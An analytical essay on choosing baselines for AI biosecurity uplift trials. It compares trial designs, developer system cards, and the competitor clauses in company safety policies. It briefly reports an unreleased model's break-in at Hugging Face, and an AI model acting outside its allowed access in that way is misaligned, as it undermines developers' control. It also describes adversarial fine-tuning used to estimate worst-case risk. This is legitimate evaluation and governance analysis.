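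Researchers should fix the list of models before the trial and record the exact version of each. They can also ask the companies that provide the models to keep those versions running until the trial ends. Open-weight models are easier to keep fixed because researchers can store their own copies.

The list also needs a cut-off date. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A list dated 20 July would have included it as a commercial model with its safeguards on. If the release went to plan, a list dated two weeks later should have included it with its safeguards removed.

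Finally, a current-model baseline needs an expiry date, since a report may stay in use long after better models have appeared. A fixed date is simple but can be too late if a much stronger model comes out the next month. The developer could add a second rule that the baseline also expires if a newly available model, working alone, beats the best model on the list by more than a set margin. The developer can test this without human participants. Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest using model-only tests for routine screening and keeping trials with people for systems close to release, or for setting a baseline in a new field.

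### Partial access in TasteVal

A control group can also have AI for one part of a task but not another. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in a test of research skill unrelated to weapons. They wanted to compare how well people and models design AI experiments and interpret the results, without differences in programming ability affecting the scores.

They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each. Experts and models described their experiments to the same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote and ran the code. Both had up to 40 hours on a powerful chip and 120 hours overall. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

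The experts therefore had a current model for programming but no AI help with scientific judgement, which puts the baseline somewhere between web search and existing models. This baseline is suitable for testing whether a model's judgement matches an unaided expert's, but it can't show whether the model would improve on experts who also use AI to plan their work.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best expert attempt on a task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The baseline is demanding because it compares the best of two or more experts on each task with the average of the model's six runs.

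Opus 5.5's lead looks smaller against another model than against the experts. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, a slightly older Anthropic model, both refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. On the other seven tasks, Opus 5.5 was 2.25 times as efficient as the experts and Fable 5.1 was 1.68 times as efficient. The ratio of these estimates makes Opus 5.5 about 1.3 times as efficient as Fable 5.1, although both estimates are very uncertain.

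The experts' results depended partly on how well Opus 4.8 could program, so Jaffe and Sherburn reasonably date the expert baseline by that model's release. How soon such a baseline becomes outdated depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled every three months, or quadrupled every six. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, a gain of about a third in six months.

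### A specification for an imagined biology test

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in February 2027. It wants to know whether the model would help biology graduates solve laboratory problems better than the tools they already have. It could specify the trial like this:

| Decision | Specification |
|---|---|
| Test | 40 unpublished written questions about harmless organisms, with the score as a percentage |
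| Participants | 400 biology graduates without virology experience, in four random groups of 100 |
| Tools for everyone | Web search, the three best commercial models from other companies as sold, and the best open-weight model with its refusals removed |
| Extra model for each group | The developer's old model with safeguards on; the old model with them off; the new model with them on; the new model with them off |
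| Meaning of "safeguards off" | No outside filters and no trained refusals |
| Restricted models | Not included, but named in the report |
| Skill | Eight hours of practice with the group's own tools; groups balanced on earlier AI use |
| Limits and pay | 12 hours for the test, $50 of model use, hourly pay and a bonus for correct answers |
| Models alone | Every model on the same questions, with equal effort on prompts and tools; half the questions choose the best existing model and half score it |
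| Refusals | Logged, but the final answer decides the mark |
| Main comparison | New model against old model, both with safeguards on |
| Second comparison | New model against old model, both with safeguards off |
| Reference scores | People's scores and the higher-of-two score, for existing models and for the new one |
| Largest acceptable gain | Six points, set before the trial |
| Model list | Exact versions, with a cut-off of 1 December 2026 |
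| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or earlier if a newly available model alone beats the best existing one by six points |

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, each comparison between groups of 100 people has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of six points. Paying 400 people for 20 hours each at $28 an hour, the rate Zhang and colleagues paid, would cost $224,000 before bonuses. The developer would still have to justify choosing six points.

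The developer can switch off its own models' safeguards, so using those models for the four groups solves the access problem. The other tools keep the comparison realistic, because a participant whose request the developer's model refuses can try a competitor's model or the unrestricted open-weight one. If the two groups with the old model get similar scores, that model's safeguards probably make little difference to people who have those alternatives.

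## Comparing a new model with models already available

A trial that gives its control group current models may need thousands of participants, so developers more often compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they have already tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, calls this a relative capability assessment in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

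A developer can clear a new model by showing that it is weaker than one already judged safe. If the new model is about as capable as a model that is safe only because of its safeguards, it should be safe with similar safeguards. Both conclusions depend on the earlier judgement, so a developer that underestimated the risk from the old model will repeat the mistake with every model it clears by comparison.

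### When the comparison fails

The comparison is least reliable near a threshold of concern. Suppose danger begins at a score of about 60 and a measurement can be wrong by five points. A rise from 30 to 34 is harmless even with that error, but after a rise from 54 to 58 the true score could be above 60. The Frontier Model Forum accepts modest gains without deeper testing only when the model is far from the threshold.

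Comparing each release only with the previous one also allows the ratcheting described earlier. A developer can avoid this by always comparing with the last model that had a full assessment. According to the Forum, many developers also decide in advance what size of gain or length of time will trigger more thorough testing.

A model can score lower than its predecessor and still be more dangerous if it can do something new, such as operate a computer. The Forum recommends asking experts whether such an ability changes the risk, regardless of benchmark scores.

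Even the order of two models can depend on the software that runs the test. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives scores from an old and an updated version of its setup for the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old version and lost by 55% to 59% on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable, but it means the test can't show which model knows more virology.

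The same test shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the updated version, about 36 points above the average virologist and one point below Mythos 5.

### Clearing a model because a stronger one exists

Anthropic has used relative arguments for several releases in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, argues similarly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes that model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, the most capable model Anthropic then offered to the public. That wording allows for an advantage in one subject, and Opus 5 did beat Mythos 5, which is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5, on one version of the virology test.

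A stronger model may exist without being available to most people. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, its most capable model was Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. If Mythos Preview was below a fixed threshold of ability, Opus 4.8 was probably below it too. But an attacker without access to Mythos Preview could still have gained from the release of Opus 4.8.

### Anthropic's virology trials

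Anthropic has also compared people using a new model with people using an older one. To test Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with PhDs, but no weapons or biodefence expertise, to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus. The procedure had already been published in the scientific literature. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Each person had 16 working hours. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

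People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but says only that they were better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. Its written results don't give an average for the internet-only group. With groups of ten and twelve, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so even a large improvement over the older model could have gone undetected.

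Mythos Preview did at least as well without a human participant, averaging 4.0 critical failures in five runs. This suggests that these biologists added little to what the model could write by itself.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 may not be randomised. The same average of 6.6 appears in the earlier card for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic probably reused that group's results. Together, the two cards cover four models:

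| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Change from the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | −2.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | +1.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | −2.3 |

People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had one less day, or by chance. People with Mythos Preview had 2.3 fewer critical failures than those with Opus 4.6, the most recent model, but only 1.3 fewer than those with Opus 4.5, the best earlier result. A developer that always compares with the latest model will overstate its progress after a weak release. The best earlier result is a safer reference for claims about what people could already do, although picking the best of several small groups favours groups that did well by chance.

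Anthropic also changed the result it would count as a warning. For Opus 4.5, it had said in advance that fewer than 4.5 critical failures, or an average score more than twice that of the internet-only group, would be an important signal of growing ability. In the Opus 4.6 card, it lowered the failure threshold to 1.8, arguing that this better represented the difficulty of turning a protocol into laboratory work. Mythos Preview, with 4.3 critical failures, would have met the old criterion but fallen far short of the new one. The new threshold is a better test of whether a protocol might work, since one critical failure is enough to ruin it, but the old one was more useful as an early warning.

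### The same score against two baselines

Anthropic published enough data on Opus 4.5 to calculate its gain over both web search and an earlier model. People with Opus 4.5 scored 66.8 out of 100 on average, which Anthropic reports as 1.97 times the score of the internet-only control group, so the control group averaged about 33.9. In an earlier trial, people with Opus 4 scored 49.8, or 1.82 times the score of that trial's control group, which implies a control average of about 27.4.

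Anthropic gave everyone in the Opus 4 trial two days and everyone in the Opus 4.5 trial four, and attributes the higher control score to the extra time. Two simple estimates of what people with Opus 4 would have scored in four days are 56.3, if they gained the same 6.5 points as the control group, and 61.7, if they still scored 1.82 times as high as the control group.

| Comparison group | Its score | Gain from Opus 4.5 |
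|---|---|---|
| Internet only, four days | 33.9 | 32.9 points |
| Opus 4, two days, as measured | 49.8 | 17.0 points |
| Opus 4, four days, adding 6.5 points | 56.3 | 10.5 points |
| Opus 4, four days, multiplying by 1.82 | 61.7 | 5.1 points |

Opus 4.5 nearly doubled people's scores compared with web search, but improved them by perhaps five to ten points compared with Opus 4, after allowing for the extra time. A developer could honestly describe the same model as a major source of uplift or as a modest improvement on its predecessor.

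These figures are less exact than they look. In the next card, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 group's average as 61 instead of 66.8, and its account of the trial didn't explain the change. The lower average alone would reduce the unadjusted gain over Opus 4 from 17 points to about 11.

The Opus 4.6 card also includes a trial of creative biology, in which 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Anthropic gave one group Opus 4.6 and the other only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but Anthropic found no significant difference between people using Opus 4.6 and people using Opus 4.5. The card does not make clear whether the Opus 4.5 users took part in the same trial. If each group had about ten people, the lack of a significant difference between the two models is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 added nothing beyond Opus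 4.5.

### The Mythos trials

Anthropic's Mythos Preview card defines uplift by comparison with the tools available in 2023, but one of its trials used a different standard. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and outside experts graded the plans. To count as notable, a plan had to be workable and depend heavily on the model, and the results had to be "distinguishable from prior model generations". No plan was both workable and heavily dependent on the model, so the last condition did not affect the outcome. But if Opus 4.6 had already helped someone write a workable plan, Mythos Preview could have done the same without meeting the standard.

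The card published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 relies less on comparisons between groups of people. Anthropic gave seven PhD chemists access to the model and three others only the internet, and reports significant uplift over the internet-only group. The card describes no group with an earlier model, so we can't tell from this result how much of that help Mythos Preview would have provided. In the biology trial, all five teams of three used the model. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, and every plan they produced had at least one critical gap.

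In another exercise, six pairs, each a biologist and a language-model expert, had to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three pairs with one. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but if the two kinds of pair were equally good, those without a specialist would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

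Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. The pairs took 16 hours, which is about 36 times as fast as that estimate, assuming eight-hour days. All six pairs used Mythos 5, so the exercise doesn't show how quickly people could have done the work with Opus 4.8.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, though less clearly than earlier models had. It released Fable 5 with additional filters for biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers one of these filters goes instead to the latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time. If the filters work, someone who could already use Opus 4.8 gains almost nothing from Fable 5 on those requests, even if the gain over web search is large.

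The same card includes one comparison with other companies' products. Anthropic thinks that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, but does not currently judge this risk to be higher than for other models on the market. It names no models and gives no figures, so readers can't check the comparison.

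Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a fixed scale from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, the same as the median across all experts for Mythos Preview. Some biologists had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which allowed a direct comparison with the predecessor, and they rated the newer model equal or lower.

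*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably remains below the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that this conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated help with chemical weapons. One of those three gave the model a 0, while the other two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The review also criticises Anthropic for not having an outside organisation check the judgement.

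### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

The choice of comparison matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them after release. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack. The biology training used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web, while the cyber training used hacking exercises.

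Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained model with OpenAI's own o3 and with open-weight models from other developers. It did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level in both subjects. It may have been slightly better at biology than the other open-weight models, but not by enough to advance the frontier substantially. They report that these results contributed to the decision to release.

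The comparison with o3 tested gpt-oss against a fixed threshold. If o3 was below High, a weaker model should be too. But gpt-oss could still know a lot, since o3 had outscored 94% of the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The comparison is also weak evidence of what the release added to the unrestricted tools attackers already had, because o3 was available only through OpenAI's services, with safeguards.

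The open-weight rivals were a better baseline for that question. They did not get the same hostile training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous and so worked against the case for release. But a comparison made in August 2025 could not include training methods that attackers might develop later. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people often find better ways to use a model soon after its release. It recommends leaving a margin for this or giving the assessment an expiry date, though an expiry date does little good once the weights are public.

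Both comparisons supported release, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them. It would have had to choose if gpt-oss had exceeded the High threshold but only matched other open-weight models.

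## Which baseline developers' safety policies name

OpenAI had already written rules for that case. Like other large AI companies, it publishes a policy on which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was the version in force when gpt-oss came out.

A developer's safety policy can use a baseline in its capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and in a competitor clause, which covers what the company may do once another developer has a similar model with weaker protection. A company can fix the baseline in its threshold and let it move in its competitor clause. The company would then class a model as dangerous because the model goes far beyond the tools of some past year, but might still release it with lighter safeguards because a rival's model is just as dangerous.

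In October 2025, GovAI counted thirteen organisations with a published policy and found that at least six of them compare risk with competitors' models in some way.

| Policy | Baseline in the threshold | What a competitor's release can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021 | Required safeguards, under three conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Resources of 2023 | Required safeguards |
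| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No generative AI | Security of the model's weights |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this particular model | Whether a model counts as critical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | The model's risk level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Unclear |

### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices, meaning help they would not otherwise have had. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For practical purposes, this is a pre-AI baseline, because ChatGPT had not been released. GPT-3, an early language model, existed in 2021 but was far weaker than the chatbots that followed. The baseline does not change as other companies' models improve.

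Other parts of the framework treat dates differently. OpenAI tracks a type of harm only if people cannot "currently" cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI, and it mentions 2021 only as an example. The High threshold for AI that speeds up AI research uses a 2024 baseline. The High threshold for cyberattacks has no date and applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. It is unclear whether a bottleneck still counts as existing if a rival's model has already removed it.

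Other companies' models matter more once a model has crossed a threshold. An internal group of OpenAI leaders then judges whether the safeguards are good enough, considering, among other things, the baseline risk from other developers' models. The competitor clause goes further by letting OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

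These conditions apply only when OpenAI lowers its requirements, so a rival's release could still influence the group's ordinary judgement of a model without a public announcement.

If gpt-oss had reached the High threshold, OpenAI would have had difficulty using the clause. It would have had to show that gpt-oss was better protected than rival open-weight models, even though users can remove refusals from any open-weight model. Filtering the training data might have met this requirement.

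Closed models pose a different problem, because outsiders can't see all of a company's safeguards. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. If so, it will rarely be able to confirm anything rigorously about a closed rival.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) links the decision to an unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to OpenAI's finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Outside organisations are to take part in the revision.

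OpenAI doesn't seem to have released the new version of its framework. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing one. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for safety arguments during training, but this may be a separate document. The company's *Safety* page listed no revised framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The 2021 baseline therefore probably still applies.

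### Anthropic's changes since 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined its danger levels by how much risk a model added over a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. Anthropic could move a model to a lower level if defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available, for example through a new textbook, but not if the information had become available through other companies' language models.

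Anthropic's stated reason in the policy was to avoid a "race to the bottom". If another company posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic to pose the same risk. According to GovAI, the only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

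In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this exception with a much broader clause and kept it in the May 2025 version. The clause applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that its addition to the risk would be "small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. It also committed to keeping its safeguards more conservative than the other developer's, according to a 2025 Frontier Model Forum report on thresholds.

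The new clause did not change how Anthropic decided whether a model was dangerous before safeguards. The Forum's report describes a fixed 2023 baseline for those assessments, with competitors' models considered only in later ones. In 2023, Anthropic had excluded competitors' models from both parts of the policy, apart from the emergency exception, but from late 2024 it excluded them only from the threshold.

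Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A comparison with competitors can therefore now affect whether Anthropic pauses development, as well as how strongly it protects a model. But the system card for Mythos Preview, which came out after version 3, still measures uplift against the tools of 2023.

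### What "2023" includes

The year 2023 is a poor dividing line between a world with chatbots and one without, because ChatGPT was already out when the year began and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in March. A "2023 baseline" could mean the web of that year without language models, the chatbots available in January, or those available in December.

People who write about these policies interpret the baseline date differently. GovAI gives an example of a baseline in which people have only the models available in 2023, but Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other advanced AI systems from its baseline.

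The choice of baseline can change a decision. Suppose people score 10 on a test with the web alone, 14 with a chatbot from January 2023, 20 with one from December 2023, and 30 with a new model. The new model's gain is then 20, 16 or 10 points, depending on the baseline. A developer that treats 15 points as the limit would add safeguards under the first two baselines but not the third. On some tasks, such as those in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, the choice may make little difference.

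A developer could remove the ambiguity by naming the language models its baseline includes, or by stating that it includes none. OpenAI's choice of a 2021 baseline avoids most of the ambiguity because few language models were available then.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's threshold compares a model's help with what attackers could do without generative AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes the threshold as applying to a model that gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional severe harm over a "baseline without generative AI". This baseline has no date. It clearly excludes chatbots, but it apparently allows newer papers and videos, which a 2021 baseline would exclude, so it is close to the web-search condition in today's uplift trials.

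Google DeepMind considers competitors' models when it decides how well to protect a model's weights against theft. It may lower the recommended security if the model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The previous version of its framework, from February 2025, was broader, because the company's adoption of the protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025 but kept a statement that some measures do much less good unless the whole industry takes them.

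Meta builds the comparison into its critical threshold, which applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally capable models, neither meets this test, because the scenario could still occur with the other. GovAI finds it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. Taken literally, it would hardly ever apply, since a few determined people might succeed with no model at all. Meta's high and moderate levels depend instead on how much uplift a model gives towards the scenario.

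Microsoft's threshold also uses a baseline that changes over time. When Microsoft rates a model's abilities as low, medium, high or critical, it considers the uplift over currently available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". Each stronger open-weight release can therefore lower the rating of the next Microsoft model. Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, this helps a company whose own models are behind the frontier more than it helps one at the frontier. The comparison is one part of Microsoft's assessment, which also covers safeguards and conditions in society.

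Amazon's wording is the hardest to interpret. Its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks refer to material uplift beyond public research or "existing tools, such as internet search". The example suggests a web-search baseline, but chatbots are existing tools too, and GovAI thinks the phrase might include other models. Amazon could therefore report either its models' gain over web search or their usually much smaller gain over existing models without contradicting its policy.

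### The EU Code and state laws

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. The passage that METR quotes on these levels does not specify what developers should compare a model with.

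The Code is more specific about competitors where it covers protecting model weights. According to GovAI, Commitment 6, on security, appears to let a developer compare its model with open models. This makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. GovAI finds it less clear whether the Code allows the same comparison under Commitment 5, on safety measures.

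California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It sets no baseline year for these thresholds, but its definition of catastrophic risk provides a partial baseline by excluding risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore discount information found in a textbook, but not information available only from another company's chatbot. Anthropic made almost the same distinction in 2023. The exclusion covers only information, so it gives little guidance on models that help someone plan a project or work out why an experiment failed.

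New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is based largely on California's law and also leaves developers to set their own thresholds.

Companies may end up with one document for regulators and another for their own decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the California law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). It said its Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

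### One result under three policies

In a hypothetical trial, people with basic technical training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous biology project. The success rate is 10% with the tools of 2021, 38% with a rival's open-weight model that has no effective safeguards, and 40% with the developer's new model. The policies don't put a number on "meaningful" uplift, so this example uses a threshold of 15 percentage points.

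| Policy | Comparison | Result | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% against 10% | Gain of 30 points | High; strong safeguards before release |
| Microsoft | 40% against 38% | Gain of 2 points | Probably below high; lighter safeguards |
| Meta | The scenario with and without this model | Possible without it | Not critical |

OpenAI could then use its competitor clause. The rival's model has no effective safeguards, so almost any protection would be stronger, and OpenAI would mainly have to decide whether lighter safeguards would meaningfully increase overall risk. If it decided that they would not, its safeguards could end up not much stronger than Microsoft's. OpenAI would still have classed the model as High and would have to tell the public that it had lowered its requirements, while Microsoft could reach a similar outcome through an ordinary rating. Meta might restrict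 the model anyway if it measured uplift relative to web search when applying its high and moderate levels.

Now suppose the rival's model is closed and well protected, and the best open-weight model gets people to only 15%. OpenAI's result doesn't change, but OpenAI can no longer use the competitor clause, because the rival has comparable safeguards. Microsoft's gain rises from 2 points to 25, which would probably put the model at its high level. Meta's decision depends on how literally it reads its definition. On a strict reading, the new model isn't critical, because some people still succeed without it, but it might be critical if the question is whether the scenario has become much more likely.

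The new model and its score are the same in both cases. OpenAI's threshold gives the same result in both, while Microsoft's rating depends on whether another company has published its own model's weights.

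## The arguments for a fixed and for a moving baseline

Other companies' releases can change how dangerous Microsoft considers its own model, but they don't affect OpenAI's threshold. Defenders of these two approaches are partly answering different questions. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the release would change, while a government worried about attacks wants to know how much easier attacks have become overall.

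Most of the dispute is between a pre-AI baseline with a fixed date and a current-model baseline that moves with each release. A developer could also choose a fixed baseline that includes AI, such as the chatbots available in December 2023.

### The case for current models

Attackers can already use the models on the market, so withholding a new model can prevent only the harm that model would add. In the hypothetical trial used to compare company policies, people succeeded 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 38% with a rival's unprotected open-weight model and 40% with the developer's new model. If the developer withheld its model, attackers could use the rival's, and their success rate would fall by two percentage points but remain 28 points above the 2021 rate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same argument about open-weight releases, and adds that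 most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

Withholding a model also deprives biologists and security staff of a useful tool, and releasing it with strict filters instead blocks some of their legitimate questions. These restrictions are justified if they prevent attacks, but not if attackers can get the same answers elsewhere. In that case, the developer would do more good by spending the money on safeguards for a model that would give attackers help they don't already have.

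Holding back a model could even raise total risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors, whose models may have weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could keep to a fixed standard for long without industry-wide or international rules.

A fixed baseline also stops distinguishing between models once they all exceed it. Virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the latest models score between 55% and 61%. All of them are "above expert level", which doesn't help a developer decide which one to test more thoroughly. If a new model scored 80%, comparing it with the others would single it out.

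Finally, the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, as scientists publish new methods and equipment gets cheaper. Suppose that people with today's web and equipment, but no language models, would succeed 16% of the time in the hypothetical trial. A developer using the 2021 baseline would credit its model with a gain of 30 points, six of which came from these other changes. This is a good argument against an old date, but not against leaving AI out of the baseline, since a developer could compare its model with people who have today's web and no language models.

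### How small gains add up

The main argument for a fixed baseline is that small increases in risk can add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper by Chen and Alaga also titled *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, warns that each model in a series can look safe while their combined risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose people score 20 on a test without language models, and each of five successive models raises their score by another six points. Suppose also that a developer treats a gain of 10 points as an alarm.

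| Release | Score with the model | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 32 | 6 | 12 (alarm) |
| Third | 38 | 6 | 18 (alarm) |
| Fourth | 44 | 6 | 24 (alarm) |
| Fifth | 50 | 6 | 30 (alarm) |

No release exceeds the limit when compared with the previous model, but the second does when compared with the fixed baseline. By the fifth release, the total gain over that baseline is three times the limit.

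This holds for any series of releases. If S₀ is the score without language models and Sₙ is the score with the nth model, then

Sₙ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁)

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the intermediate scores cancel. If the test and the kind of participant stay the same, the gain over the fixed baseline is the sum of each model's gain over its predecessor. An alarm that checks only these individual gains puts no limit on their sum.

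A company can also avoid setting off an alarm that uses a moving baseline by releasing improvements in smaller steps. A 12-point improvement released all at once would set off the alarm, but two versions released a month apart that add six points each would not, even though the public ends up with the same model. This can happen unintentionally, because a company that releases models more often will usually improve them less each time. A limit on the gain per year would prevent this, but with a limit of 10 points a year, people could still gain 30 points in three years.

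The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". Its members include several of the companies that use moving baselines, so people inside the industry worry about it too.

The complaint that a fixed baseline stops distinguishing between models applies when the developer uses a single alarm level. In the table, every release after the second sets off that alarm, so the developer learns nothing new from it. The developer can instead set several levels on the same scale, say at 10, 20 and 30 points, and tie stricter safeguards to each. The second, fourth and fifth releases would then each reach a new level. Using several levels works until people with models score close to 100, when the developer needs a harder test.

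### Comparing results over the years

Results measured against the same fixed baseline are directly comparable. If one company reports a gain of 12 points in 2026 and another reports 30 in 2029, the second model gives people more help. If each company instead measured its gain over the models current in that year, the baselines would differ, and the later gain could be smaller even though the later model was far more capable.

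In principle, a reader could add up the gains from successive trials, but the uncertainty grows with each one. In a trial with 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for a gain extends about 4.2 points either side of the estimate. For the sum of five such gains, it extends about 9.3 points either side. If one trial compared the fifth model directly with the fixed baseline, the interval would again extend only 4.2 points. That trial would also be much more likely to find a significant effect, since the smaller gains between successive models take more participants to detect.

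### Danger that remains when nobody releases anything

A moving baseline measures changes, but existing models stay dangerous even if nothing changes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competing AI companies, makes the risk depend on how far capability is ahead of safety:

D = A − X

Here A is the level of the most capable models and X is the level that society can handle safely. While D is above zero, there is some chance of disaster in every period, even during a pause in development. If that chance is a constant 2% a year, the probability of at least one disaster in five years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. A developer that compared each year's best model with the previous year's would report no added risk throughout the pause.

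*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares AI development to a mountain climb in which every stretch of climbing and every day spent high up is dangerous. Comparing a model with its predecessor measures only the danger from climbing.

The same formula shows a weakness of fixed baselines. If better vaccines or stricter screening of DNA orders raise X, the danger falls, but the gain over the tools of 2021 stays at 30 points. That gain measures how much more people can do, so a developer that wants to estimate total danger also has to consider how well society can defend itself.

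### Letting the least careful developer set the standard

GovAI describes two ways comparisons with competitors could erode safety standards. In the gradual version, each company weakens its safeguards in small steps that seem harmless on their own. In the sudden version, a race to the bottom, one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to stay competitive.

Suppose five companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one then lowers its rate to 20%. If the other four promise only to stay more protective than the worst company, they could all drop to 25%. They would then let through 75% of dangerous requests instead of 5%, or 15 times as many. OpenAI's clause includes such a promise, but its more important condition is that lowering the safeguards must not meaningfully increase overall risk.

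Companies can also use each other's lowered safeguards to justify their own. Once the four have lowered their safeguards, the first company can cite them as a reason not to restore its own. If developers also take account of models they expect competitors to release, they can justify lowering safeguards before any company has done so. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

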